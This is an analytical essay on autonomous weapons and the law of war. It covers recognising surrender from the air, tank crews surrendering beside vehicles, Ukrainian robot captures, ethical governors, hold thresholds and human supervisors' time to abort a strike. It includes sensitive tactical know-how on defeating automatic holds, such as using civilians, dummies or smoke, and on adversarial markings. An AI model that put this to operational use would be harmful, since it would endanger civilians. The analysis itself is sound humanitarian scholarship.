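Umbrello and Wood's main example is set in the First Gulf War. A Coalition tank brigade, far from civilians and other friendly troops, meets an Iraqi platoon that has rifles but no visible means of calling for support. The rifles can't harm the tanks. On their reading, the platoon is arguably hors de combat, although its members are healthy, armed and not surrendering. The tank crews may drive past, disarm the Iraqis or capture them, but may not simply open fire. If Coalition foot soldiers are walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis become lawful targets again because they could kill some of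 those soldiers.

They apply the same reasoning to an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, that passes over fighters who can't hit it. The fighters are arguably out of combat while the drone is alone, but not if it is protecting American commandos on the ground. Their status therefore changes when the commandos arrive, even if the fighters look the same on the drone's camera.

One objection is that troops on a supply train far behind the front may be defenceless against aircraft, yet the law allows attacks on them. Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct answer, but reply that the law is already inconsistent on this point, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks.

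Wood has since moved away from the reading that the tank example relies on. In his later article, he argues that an enemy is defenceless only if captured or incapacitated, because even an unarmed person can kill. On that view, the Iraqi platoon remains a lawful target until it surrenders.

An army fighting its way into a city may treat most armed enemies there as still in combat, but an army that holds the city has many of the same people in its power. Control of a district can change daily. In their joint paper, Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single programmed test will work everywhere and that commanders must be able to change a weapon's targeting rules quickly.

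### What recognition from the air would take

Wood writes that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as laying down arms and raising hands, and that some existing weapons already do. His evidence is two publications from 2015 about South Korean sentry guns, which can reportedly demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it. He gives no error rates. A sentry gun also watches the same ground from a fixed position, which makes gestures easier to recognise than they would be from a moving aircraft.

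These signals are small when seen from above. From a height of 40 metres, each pixel of the thermal drone camera described earlier covers 5.75 centimetres of ground. A forearm is then less than two pixels wide, and a 90-centimetre rifle is about 16 pixels long and one pixel wide. From 270 metres, the height at which one image covers the whole 100-metre danger area, the rifle is about two pixels long and the forearm is a fraction of a pixel wide. Arms raised straight up are even harder to see from directly overhead, because they hardly extend beyond the outline of the head and shoulders. To recognise these signals, a weapon would need a slanting view, a closer approach or a much sharper camera.

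A system must also detect people before it can judge their gestures. In Venkat and Anjali's test, a small standard detector found 54.5 per cent of people in thermal images. If a gesture recogniser correctly identified 95 per cent of the surrendering people it was shown, and the errors were independent, the detector and recogniser together would recognise about 52 per cent of those surrendering. A weapon that targets people will probably not attack someone it fails to detect, but one that targets vehicles may still kill that person.

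Even a good recogniser makes a weapon less effective militarily, because the weapon will spare some soldiers who are still fighting. Suppose the recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time, both for soldiers who are surrendering and for those who aren't, and that it examines 1,000 soldiers, of whom 50 are surrendering. It will miss two or three of the 50. The weapon will also hold fire on about 48 of the 950 who are still fighting, so about half of the soldiers it spares won't have surrendered. A commander who noticed this might demand a setting that requires stronger evidence of surrender, and the weapon would then kill more of the people who had surrendered. Soldiers who learned to fake surrender would make the problem worse.

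Autonomous weapons can also misidentify the objects people carry. Wood imagines a small armed drone attacking the command centre discussed earlier, where five to ten civilians work. The drone is highly reliable at recognising combat dress and moderately reliable at recognising weapons, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He supposes that it would kill three to five civilians, while a bomb would kill everyone in the building. In that case, he argues, the attacker must use the drone unless there is an overriding military reason not to.

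The drone is clearly better for the civilians on those numbers, but Wood invented them. A real attacker would need to know the drone's error rate in advance. The drone would also repeat its errors on a second look, because a cleaner who was holding a mop at the first will probably still be holding it.

### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine have already surrendered to machines, although the reported cases don't show whether a machine can recognise surrender by itself. In January 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid published a video from near Pokrovsk. *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) describes the video, in which three Russians leave a shelter with their hands up and approach a ground robot armed with a machine gun. They take off their equipment and lie down, one of them bleeding.

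The robot has AI-assisted target acquisition, but a person operates it from a safe distance. Enikos' *Βίντεο*, a Greek report relaying the Daily Mail, also describes it as remotely controlled and says an aerial drone watched the operation. Kohlmaier cautions that the video can't be independently verified.

The surrender was apparently the first of its kind on video, though not the first to happen, according to Soha's *Ukraine tung vũ khí đáng sợ*, a Vietnamese report relaying Forbes. Oleg Fedorishin, DevDroid's head of research and development, has also said that Russians surrendered to the company's robots on several occasions. Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*, a Romanian report relaying Business Insider, adds that he suspects soldiers were nearby and aerial drones were helping, though the army doesn't give manufacturers full details. He thinks robots are suited to taking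 prisoners because if a prisoner sets off a grenade, the worst result is some destroyed metal. For the same reason, an operator can wait to see whether a surrender is genuine.

President Zelensky said in April 2026 that Ukraine had for the first time captured a position and its defenders with only aerial drones and ground robots. People may still have been watching even though no infantry took part, and Antena 3's account does not specify who controlled the machines. In October Kyiv claimed a much larger success, the capture of more than 250 Russians in an operation that used robots dropped behind enemy lines and armoured carriers packed with explosives (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). The ground robots were remotely controlled, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026), a German report on the same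 operation.

Russians have also surrendered to aerial drones. Antena 3 reports that some held written messages up to the camera, while others followed instructions that the drones dropped or broadcast. Ukraine had published a video in 2022 explaining how to surrender to a drone. Antena 3 doesn't say who was watching in each case, but a written message only works if a person or software can read it.

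People were controlling the robots in the January and October cases. The public record also probably overrepresents successful surrenders, because an army gains from publishing film of them and has little reason to publish film of a machine killing someone whose hands were up.

### A crew that surrenders beside its vehicle

Suppose an autonomous munition is searching for enemy tanks. The crew of a broken-down tank have turned the turret backwards, opened the hatches and climbed out, and are standing beside the tank with their hands raised. Sparrow describes these as the usual signs of surrender for a tank crew. But the tank still matches the target profile, and surrendering in the accepted way leaves the crew inside the danger area.

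The law is not entirely clear on this case. Article 41 forbids making the crew "the object of attack", but the munition is aimed at the tank. Umbrello and Wood note that nearby fighting may harm people who are hors de combat without breaching that article. The rule against excessive harm refers only to civilians. On a narrow reading, the attacker could lawfully destroy the tank and kill all three crew members. Sparrow treats the whole unit as having surrendered, which seems the better reading because the crew used the tank itself to signal surrender.

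**Visible signals.** Sparrow thinks a robot might recognise a reversed turret and open hatches as signs of surrender. A turret is easier to see than a hand because it is larger. Even at 39 centimetres per pixel, a five-metre gun barrel would span about 13 pixels. Recognising these signs could save the crew if the munition has a suitable camera and its designers have programmed it to respond. It wouldn't help if the turret had jammed, and the munition couldn't tell whether the crew was only pretending to surrender.

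States could agree on a radio beacon that units would use to signal surrender to autonomous weapons. Sparrow finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, but not for every infantry soldier or militia. A crew would be safe if its beacon still worked and the weapon could receive the signal through any jamming, but a crew escaping from a burning tank might never switch the beacon on. States could declare that only the beacon counts as surrender, but then anyone with a broken one could not surrender to an autonomous weapon. If older signals still counted, weapons would have to recognise them too.

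**Protective emblems.** A weapon could learn to recognise the red cross or red crescent, but a tank crew has no right to display either. The emblem might protect a medic who came to treat them, if the munition could detect it. At 40 metres, an armband 10 centimetres wide covers about two pixels in the same thermal camera's image, and a painted cross may hardly show because it is about as warm as the surface around it. Sparrow suggests radio beacons for hospital ships, which are easier to equip. On land, Wood notes, Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for medical evacuation as well as for supplies and assaults, so a vehicle's shape is weak evidence of how it is being used.

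**Limiting targets to objects.** The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The weapon could then not target crew members as they walked away, but a strike on the tank could still kill them beside it, where they are most likely to be when they surrender. Aiming only at the tank's gun would reduce the danger, but Sparrow points out that even a small strike there can kill the crew. Wood concedes in a footnote that surrendering crews and wounded people lying near vehicles present additional challenges, though he thinks engineers and commanders can overcome them.

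Restricting the munition to vehicles that were firing would protect a crew that had left its tank, because a silent tank would never trigger it. Sparrow objects that the enemy would soon learn to stop shooting whenever such a weapon was near, and would be entitled to do so. The weapon could still suppress enemy fire, but it could not attack tanks moving into position.

He thinks it is more promising to confine autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. For example, a submerged submarine normally surfaces to surrender, which takes it out of the setting where an underwater weapon would attack it. Tanks are a harder case because their crews can surrender without leaving the area where the weapon strikes.

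### Can a weapon that targets people obey these rules?

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violating these protections. It argues that, as with any autonomous weapon, users must judge a strike before they know the target, and that a generalised target profile is unlikely to cover all the ways people show that they are wounded, surrendering or harmless.

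The ICRC also argues from the ban on denying quarter, which means conducting hostilities on the basis that nobody will survive. If an army releases a swarm of munitions that strike anything shaped like a human, the first explosions might wound some soldiers and persuade others to drop their weapons, but the remaining munitions would keep striking because the survivors still match the target profile. The ICRC thinks this may breach the ban, depending on the circumstances, even if nobody ordered that there be no survivors.

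Whether releasing the swarm violates the ban depends on what the ban requires. Sparrow distinguishes a duty not to intentionally deny people the chance to surrender from a duty to ensure they have that chance. A commander who released the swarm while wishing it could recognise surrender might meet the first duty but would fail the second.

The best case against the ICRC's view builds on Wood's point that the law doesn't require every attacker to see as well as an infantryman. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and see who is helpless, so the law requires him to spare more people than a pilot who strafes the same trench at high speed. If the pilot's attack can be lawful, so can the use of an autonomous weapon that recognises helpless people no better than the pilot does. Where no civilians are expected and few soldiers are likely to surrender, such a weapon may do no worse than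 artillery.

The comparison with artillery weakens the longer a weapon operates after launch. Sparrow discusses a torpedo that may travel for up to forty minutes. If the target surrenders after launch, he regards the sinking as a tragedy but not a crime, because a person checked that ship when firing. He calls this a weapon on a "tight leash". A weapon on a "long leash" searches a wide area for a long time, and nobody has checked the particular target. The chance that it meets someone who has surrendered grows with the number of units it might strike and the time it spends searching, although captors eventually remove prisoners from the battlefield. Sparrow remains undecided about long-leash weapons that can't recognise surrender.

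Wood's comparison between the infantryman and the pilot also counts against some of the weapons he defends. A small drone hovering ten metres from a trench may record as much as an infantryman would see, including a man with no rifle holding up his hands. Anyone watching the video would have to hold fire, and it would be odd if an army could avoid that duty by having nobody watch.

Wood is closer to the ICRC on the swarm than his general argument suggests. He accepts in a footnote that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would be unlawful. He says autonomous weapons will therefore arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of combat, or armies must use them in a way that avoids the problem, such as a single strike that can't be followed by another on the wounded. But a single strike could still hit a soldier who surrendered while the weapon was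 searching, which is one of the ICRC's worries.

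## Weapons that hold fire automatically

The Harpy already breaks off an attack by itself when its target radar stops transmitting. A weapon could also break off when people come near the target, but it would need a sensor that can detect them and rules for acting on the sensor's data. The main designs for such rules are the "ethical governor", which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues tested in simulation, and "minimally-just" AI, which was published as a concept.

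### From a detection to a hold

Suppose a munition homes in on radar signals and also carries a thermal camera. It finds a radar on a lorry and, before diving, points the camera at the danger area. The software detects a warm shape beside the lorry and estimates a 30 per cent chance that it is a person. The user has set a threshold of 5 per cent, so the munition holds fire and keeps circling.

The hold suspends the attack. If later images show nobody, the munition can check that the radar is still there and resume. If the person stays, it can divert to another radar in the engagement area. When its fuel runs low, it has to cancel the attack, for example by making its warhead safe and coming down in an empty field that the planners chose before launch. Once the munition has begun its dive, it can only steer away, and it must do so before the last abort point.

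Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when its camera doesn't give a usable image. An image without detections doesn't prove that the road is empty, so the software needs a separate test of whether the camera could have shown a person. If the image fails that test, a weapon designed to be cautious holds fire. The enemy can then stop it with a smoke grenade, which gives the user a reason to prefer a weapon that strikes unless it detects somebody.

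An automatic hold works without a radio link, which is its main advantage over a human supervisor when the enemy is jamming. But without a link, nobody can signal a ceasefire to the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher describe two requirements in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. If an unmanned aircraft carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost its link, the weapon was not to select new targets by itself. An autonomous weapon that couldn't finish its engagement in the time its commander intended had to end it or get an operator's input. The ICRC wants any weapon that its user can't supervise and switch off to have a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, plus a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. A 1907 treaty had already required certain naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

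### The ethical governor

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey, reports that people generally credit Arkin's team at Georgia Tech with the first working example of ethical reasoning by a machine. The team called its system a governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and can block or change the attack.

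The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is in the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It compares these with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Even if the attack breaks none of them, the governor still blocks it unless at least one rule of engagement requires it.

An attack that passes both checks goes to a collateral damage estimator. The estimator starts with the most effective weapon and compares release positions to find the one that does the least harm. If every position does too much harm, it repeats the search with a weaker weapon. A table sets the limit on harm according to the target's military necessity, which has five levels. It permits no collateral damage at the lowest level and a high amount at the highest. The team made up the values in the table and the blast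 radii of the weapons.

With funding from the US Army Research Office, the team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a position from which the drone could drop a 500-pound bomb and spare both buildings. The people in the taxi might still have died, but the governor allowed the strike because the table permitted limited harm.

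The governor repeats its checks each time the software proposes an attack, so it could account for a taxi that arrived before the bomb's release, but not for one that arrived while the bomb was falling.

The design also depends on sensors that can tell who is a combatant and give a reliable measure of certainty. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure this in a war where soldiers may not wear uniforms. The simulation did not address this problem, because it tested what the governor did with correct descriptions of a scene, not whether a drone could produce them. If the detector misses the people in the taxi, the governor will apply its rules as if the taxi were empty.

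### What followed the governor

Even Arkin was unclear about the Pentagon's plans for the governor. In an article by the technology writer Paul Hyman, he says researchers hand in a finished project and "get little or no feedback", although the department kept talking to him. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a companion prototype that advises operators about their responsibility before a mission, and discusses the consequences of letting operators override the system.

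Later work mostly moved away from weapons. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for healthcare. According to the 2018 survey, it monitors how a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver treat each other. Other researchers built a "consequence engine", which simulates the results of possible actions before a robot chooses one. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applied formal verification to such an engine, a mathematical proof that the software obeys a rule in every situation its model covers. Such a proof could rule out a programming error in the software that makes a weapon hold fire, but it couldn't show that the camera will detect a bus.

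*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) lists newer designs that combine learned risk estimates with explicit rules. It criticises governors for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine departs from acceptable behaviour. The criticism applies to the earlier example of fifty munitions, because a governor that examined one strike at a time would never calculate the campaign's total.

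### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of a "maximally-just" system, one that reasons about everything a weapon may or must do. They think such broad reasoning could introduce fatal errors. They propose instead that people choose the target and the weapon carry a short, fixed list of things it must not hit. The list contains protected places, protected symbols such as the red cross, and signs of surrender, including radio beacons. If one unexpectedly appears in the target area, the weapon overrides its order and switches to a failsafe action.

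The weapon holds fire only for something unexpected, meaning anything the planners missed or that arrived later, so the design is well suited to changes between activation and strike. If the planners already know about a red cross on a roof and attack anyway, the weapon doesn't overrule them.

But most civilians who arrive late don't display a protected symbol. One disaster that Galliott and Scholz say AI in weapons might prevent is a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge while a passenger train is crossing, as happened at Grdelica. A passenger train carries no red cross, and nobody on board is surrendering. The weapon would have to recognise trains, or people in general, to spare it, and its designers would face the same detection problems as other designers.

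Protective emblems such as the red cross may be hard for a weapon to detect. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues argue in *A next generation protective emblem* that the emblem's visibility hasn't kept up with weapons technology. A seeker that detects only radar signals can't detect a red cross painted on a roof. A list of protected locations avoids this problem if the locations are correct. In Syria, aid organisations emailed their locations to the UN's humanitarian office, which passed them to the warring parties without verifying them, and the data could contain errors.

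| | Ethical governor | Minimally-just AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the attack | The weapon's own software | People |
| What it checks | Prohibitions, rules of engagement, expected damage | Protected symbols and places, signs of surrender |
| Ordinary passers-by | Adds them to the expected casualties | Doesn't list them separately |
| What it can do | Block the attack, or change the weapon and release position | Abandon the attack |
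| How far it got | Simulation | Concept, with no prototype reported in 2018 |

### Where to set the threshold

A hold can be wrong in two ways: the weapon may strike when civilians are present, or hold when nobody is there. Let H be the cost of the wrong strike and A the cost of the needless hold. If p is the probability that civilians are present, then striking has an expected cost of pH and holding has an expected cost of (1 − p)A. Holding is better when

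pH > (1 − p)A, or p > A/(A + H)

If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a needless hold, the weapon should hold whenever the probability that civilians are present is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Holding only when civilians are "more likely than not" to be present sets the threshold at 50 per cent, which implies that killing them is no worse than losing the target.

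The formula assumes that the attacker loses nothing by holding fire when civilians are present. If the attacker counts the missed target as a loss even then, the threshold becomes A/H. When H is 19 times A, this raises the threshold from 5 per cent to 5.3 per cent. The difference is small unless A and H are close.

Using a single threshold for every situation is a poor design because H and A vary. If one death is 19 times as bad as a needless hold and the possible victims are forty people on a bus, H is 760 times A and the threshold falls to 0.13 per cent. A also depends on what the hold involves. Circling for another two minutes may be a tenth as bad as losing the target, in which case the threshold for suspending the attack when one person is at risk would be about 0.5 per cent. It therefore makes sense for a weapon to suspend an attack on weak evidence and cancel it only on stronger evidence.

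People have to choose H and A. Schmitt and Thurnher describe this as turning a person's judgement into numbers before or during the mission. They call these numbers "shut-down criteria" because the numbers determine when the weapon disengages or requests guidance from an operator. A commander could adjust them before launch or, with a working link, after a report that displaced families have entered the area. Schmitt and Thurnher warn that using the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since anyone last set them.

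### Why most holds are needless

Like the surrender recogniser, even a good presence detector gives many false alarms when civilians are rarely present. Suppose a weapon makes 10,000 engagements, and civilians are in the danger area in 2 per cent of them. The detector raises an alarm in 90 per cent of the engagements with civilians present and in 5 per cent of those without.

| | Civilians present | Nobody present | Total |
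|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon holds | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Weapon strikes | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The weapon holds fire in 180 of the 200 cases where civilians are present and strikes in the other 20. It also holds fire in 490 cases where no civilians are present, so 73 per cent of its 670 holds are needless. Although the detector finds civilians 90 per cent of the time when they are present, there is only a 27 per cent chance that they are present when it raises an alarm.

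These holds may still be right. Obeying the alarm is worthwhile if a wrong strike is at least 2.7 times as bad as a needless hold (490 divided by 180), and most people would put the ratio far higher.

Operators' experience would make this hard to believe. They would see the weapon hold fire when no civilians were there almost three times for every time it spared civilians, and some of the targets that escaped would later shoot at the operators' own side. They would see far fewer of the strikes that the detector wrongly let through. If investigators visit as few strike sites as they did in Khan's files, such a strike might never come to light. Most complaints to the designers would be about needless holds.

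Suppose the army then demands fewer false alarms, and the designers raise the detector's confidence threshold. False alarms fall from 5 to 1 per cent, but detection falls from 90 to 60 per cent. The weapon now makes 98 needless holds instead of 490, and 80 strikes with civilians present instead of 20. The change prevents 392 needless holds but adds 60 strikes with civilians present, so it is worthwhile only if one such strike is less than about 6.5 times as bad as a needless hold.

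The rule for resuming an attack after a hold can increase wrong strikes even if the detection threshold stays the same. Suppose the weapon takes a second look after each hold and strikes if that look raises no alarm. If the errors are independent, only about 25 of the 490 needless holds remain. But if the civilians in the other 180 cases haven't moved, the detector will miss them 18 times, raising wrong strikes from 20 to 38. The risk is greater if the weapon keeps looking until an image raises no alarm. By the seventh further look, it has a 52 per cent chance of having missed people who were there all along. Requiring several images in a row without an alarm would reduce this risk but use more fuel.

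All of these figures depend on the invented 90 per cent. If the chance of an alarm were instead 54.5 per cent, the figure from Venkat and Anjali's thermal test, 91 of the 200 strikes would go ahead. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to critics who treat reliability as a simple measure that anyone can derive. The objection is fair, but it also applies to a manufacturer who advertises "90 per cent detection" without specifying the light, the height and the people in the test.

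### Holding for anyone who is present

The simplest rule is to hold fire whenever the weapon detects a person who isn't a target. This is stricter than the law, which doesn't forbid every strike expected to harm civilians, but an army may adopt a stricter rule. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) points out that the law permits force against lawful targets but doesn't require it. The article argues that people's ability to show more restraint than the rules require is valuable, and that this is a reason to oppose autonomous weapons, even ones that follow the rules better than people do. Holding fire for anyone present would build in one kind of restraint, but the weapon would still lack any kind its designers hadn't thought of.

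The strict rule can also do harm. If a missile is heading for a ship with 200 people on board and a fishing boat is near the line of fire, holding fire could kill far more people than firing the defensive gun. A needless hold may then do more harm than a wrong shot, which would raise the threshold for holding fire above 50 per cent.

A weapon that weighed such cases would need to judge proportionality, which a presence sensor can't do. The sensor may detect two people near a tank, but it can't determine the military value of destroying the tank, which depends on whether the tank is firing at friendly troops or sitting far behind the front. Schmitt and Thurnher think a machine could run the standard collateral damage estimate, since that uses objective data. They add that the estimate only determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, and that somebody still has to weigh the harm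 against the advantage.

They suggest programming the weapon with a maximum number of civilian casualties for each type of target. They think a limit of one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting, and software might later raise the limit for a group of tanks. This is similar to Arkin's table. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) maintains that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional. Both can be right, because a weapon can easily look up a limit that a person has already set. The limit may be wrong by the time the weapon uses it, for example if the enemy is close to defeat and the tank hardly matters by then.

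A strike can be unlawful even if nobody is in the danger area. The ICRC holds that attackers must also consider foreseeable indirect harm. For example, a munition's camera may correctly show that nobody is near an electrical transformer, but destroying the transformer may cut off power to a hospital ten kilometres away.

### Opponents who exploit the hold

An enemy that learns that a weapon spares anything with people near it can easily protect its vehicles by parking them next to a market. Heated dummies might also work, without putting anyone at risk. Schmitt and Thurnher raise a related worry that banning weapons that perform poorly when fighters mix with civilians would reward fighters for doing so.

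Galliott and Scholz reply that faking a protected symbol is perfidy, which the law forbids. Investigators could compare a suspicious red cross with the Red Cross's own records. Their weapon holds fire only for unexpected symbols, so planners who have already identified a fake can still attack the site. They also discuss markings designed to fool image recognition. One group of researchers altered stop signs so that software classified every one as a speed limit sign, but another group found that a more realistic system made no such errors on the same signs. Galliott and Scholz still want more research, and suggest publishing the algorithms and test images so that people can find weaknesses early.

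The argument about attacks on the sensor itself is less convincing. It is that somebody who damages the seeker in self-defence isn't behaving like a protected person, so the weapon no longer needs its safeguard. That may be true of a soldier who fires a smoke grenade, but the smoke also hides the family in the next car, who didn't fire it and are still protected.

Even without an automatic hold, an enemy has a reason to hide among civilians, because any army that obeys the law must weigh their lives. The hold makes the result of hiding more predictable. A human attacker might wait, choose another weapon or accept a small risk, and the enemy can't be sure which. If the weapon follows a fixed rule, the enemy can find out by experiment how many people must stand near a lorry to protect it. Passing the decision to a person after a hold would make the result less predictable again, if a communications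 link is available.

### Users who rely on the hold

A commander who trusts the hold may launch in places that would otherwise seem too dangerous. No field study has shown this happening with autonomous weapons, but it could easily cancel the detector's benefit. In the example, 200 strikes would have hit civilians without the detector and 20 did with it. If users respond by moving to districts where civilians are present in 20 per cent of engagements, 200 strikes would hit civilians even with the detector. The weapon's record would seem to improve, because only 18 per cent of its holds would now be needless. An enemy who moved closer to civilians to exploit the hold could produce the same change.

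A detector can lead to more strikes on civilians even when the commander is careful. Suppose a commander considers a wrong strike 100 times as bad as a needless hold, and so accepts at most about a 1 per cent chance that civilians are present. Without a detector, the chance is 2 per cent and the commander doesn't launch. With the detector, the chance after a clear image is only 0.2 per cent, so the launches go ahead. Each decision is consistent with the commander's values, but 20 strikes now hit civilians, whereas none would have without the detector.

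Galliott and Scholz themselves warn that operators who leave difficult decisions to a machine may lose the skill of making them. Their warning is about more ambitious AI, but officers who get used to a weapon that catches their mistakes could also become worse at looking for civilians before launch.

### What a hold counts for in law

The ICRC's view is that built-in safeguards don't satisfy the duty of precaution by themselves. It applies this view to self-deactivation mechanisms, sensor-based fuses and any features that engineers may develop later, so an automatic hold would not be enough either. An automatic hold is arguably also a form of advance instruction, which the ICRC considers insufficient for the same duty.

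The history of mines supports this caution. A 1996 protocol required precautions such as fencing and monitoring, and limited how long mines could work. An overwhelming majority of states decided these measures weren't enough for anti-personnel mines and opted for a ban in 1997. Technical features can still matter legally alongside other limits. The treaty on cluster munitions excludes some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, but only if each submunition is designed to engage a single object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

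Fitting a weapon with an automatic hold may also create a duty to use it. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a weapon whose sensors can distinguish military from civilian aircraft. Using it with those sensors off where civilian aircraft might be present would clearly be unlawful. By the same reasoning, a user who raised the threshold until the hold never triggered would struggle to defend a strike on a crowd. This puts some limit on the pressure to reduce false alarms, although proving that a threshold was unreasonably high is much harder than proving that a sensor was off.

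### The case for a fallible check

Galliott and Scholz ask why a weapon with an advanced seeker shouldn't at least recognise a red cross and abort. They think it is wrong to leave out a safeguard that could save lives now because it won't work every time. The figures support their argument if the army would have made the same 10,000 attacks anyway. The hypothetical detector would then cut strikes on civilians from 200 to 20, and one that caught only 54.5 per cent would still cut them to 91. The safeguard could also be useful on ordinary guided bombs, since people already launch them at chosen targets.

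The argument is weaker for attacks that would not happen without the hold. A commander could avoid such attacks by approving only launches that would be acceptable if the weapon had no hold. The detector could then reduce civilian deaths but not increase them. However, the army would give up the extra targets that were probably its reason for paying for the detector.

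## Human supervision and the time needed to stop a strike

An automatic hold reacts only to things its designers anticipated. A person watching the weapon could also act on a radio message about refugees, news of a ceasefire or something odd in the picture, such as a queue forming outside a bakery. Almost all the autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor, so the safety of civilians who enter the area depends heavily on whether that person can stop a strike in time.

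### What a supervisor needs

To spare someone who walks up to a target, a supervisor needs a current view of the danger area, a working link to the weapon, attention, time to judge, and a command that the weapon can still carry out. If any of these is missing, the strike goes ahead. If each were available 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be available together only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

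The video and command links often fail together, because jamming that blocks the picture will usually block the command too. They can also fail without anybody noticing. If the video arrives two seconds late, a car travelling at 14 metres a second (about 50 km/h) is 28 metres further on than it appears, and the operator cannot see the difference on the screen.

### The last abort point

A supervisor can stop a ship's gun by switching it off at any time before it fires. A munition in flight is harder to stop because it still has to go somewhere. It may be able to climb back to its search height, disarm its warhead, or steer towards an empty area.

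Operators can redirect or call off some existing weapons after launch. A laser-guided missile flies towards a spot of laser light, so the crew can move the spot and the missile will follow. According to the US Navy, operators can redirect a Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile in flight over a satellite link. AeroVironment, which makes a small loitering munition called the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator break off an attack and start another. But such descriptions rarely include how many seconds before impact the command stops working. Many bombs that use satellite navigation to reach set coordinates have no data link, so the crew can't call off the strike after releasing them.

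For a weapon that steers away, simple mechanics gives a rough idea of the last abort point. If the weapon can accelerate sideways at a metres per second squared and has t seconds left, it can move its point of impact by

d = ½at²

A weapon that can accelerate sideways at 8 metres per second squared, slightly less than gravity, can shift its impact point by 100 metres in 5 seconds but by only 25 metres in 2.5 seconds. If the warhead is dangerous out to 50 metres, a person at the original aim point would be safe in the first case and still in danger in the second. A command that arrives slightly after the last abort point may therefore achieve almost nothing.

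A supervisor who diverts a missile also needs a new point of impact that is clear of civilians. In a city there may be no such place within 100 metres, and the missile may land in a neighbouring courtyard instead.

### The time budget

Suppose a supervisor takes 4 seconds to notice a person, 5 seconds to judge what to do and 2 seconds to give the command. Sending the picture and the command adds 1 second, for a total of 12 seconds. If the last abort point is 5 seconds before impact, the supervisor can't stop the strike in time to spare anyone who first becomes visible less than 17 seconds before impact.

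People who are outside the danger area 17 seconds before impact may be inside it when the weapon strikes, so the supervisor has to watch a wider circle. Its radius is

R = r + v(T + L)

where r is the danger radius, v is the person's speed, T is the time needed to respond and L is the time between the last abort point and impact. For a danger radius of 50 metres, a walker at 1.4 metres a second adds about 24 metres and a car at 14 metres a second adds 238. An onboard hold that responds in 1 second needs a much smaller circle:

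| Who stops the strike | Warning needed before impact | Radius to watch for walkers | Radius to watch for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 17 seconds | 74 m | 288 m |
| Onboard hold | 6 seconds | 58 m | 134 m |

With a supervisor, the circle for cars covers 33 times as much ground as the danger area, compared with 7 times as much with the onboard hold. If the thermal drone camera described earlier fitted the larger circle into one image, each pixel would span 1.1 metres on the ground. A car would be about four pixels long, and a pedestrian would be smaller than a pixel.

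Four seconds is also an optimistic estimate of how long a supervisor needs to notice someone. At the scanning rate that Russell Bernal and colleagues estimated, scanning the area once would take about two minutes for the walkers' circle and half an hour for the cars' circle. Four seconds is realistic only if something directs the supervisor's eyes to the right spot, such as movement or a box drawn by a detector.

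Cars make the judgement difficult too. At a steady 14 metres a second, a car that is inside the danger area 17 seconds before impact will have left it by then. The cars that will be in danger are those between 188 and 288 metres away and driving towards the target. On a straight road through the target, they are only about one in six of the cars within 288 metres. Aborting for every car would therefore usually be needless, but a supervisor who ignored distant cars would miss the ones about to arrive. These predictions can also fail if a vehicle stops or breaks down.

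Factory engineers solve a similar problem when they decide how far from a dangerous machine to put a sensor that stops it. The basic formula in the international standard for this, ISO 13855, is

S = KT + C

S is the minimum distance between the sensor and the hazard, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection until the machine stops, and C is an allowance for how far somebody can reach past the sensor before it responds. The standard sets K at 1.6 metres a second for walking. If a machine stops in 0.3 seconds, the sensor needs to be at least 48 centimetres from the hazard, plus the allowance.

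The formula for weapons has the same form, but the conditions in a factory are much easier. Engineers can measure how long the machine takes to stop, people in the workshop move much more slowly than a car at 50 km/h, and the machine stops without waiting for a person's decision. Designers usually also make the machine stop if a sensor fails. If there isn't enough room for the required distance, the factory can put up a fence. An army that can't detect approaching civilians far enough away to stop its weapon in time has to choose a different weapon, place or time of attack, or accept that its supervisor can't spare civilians who arrive late.

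### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

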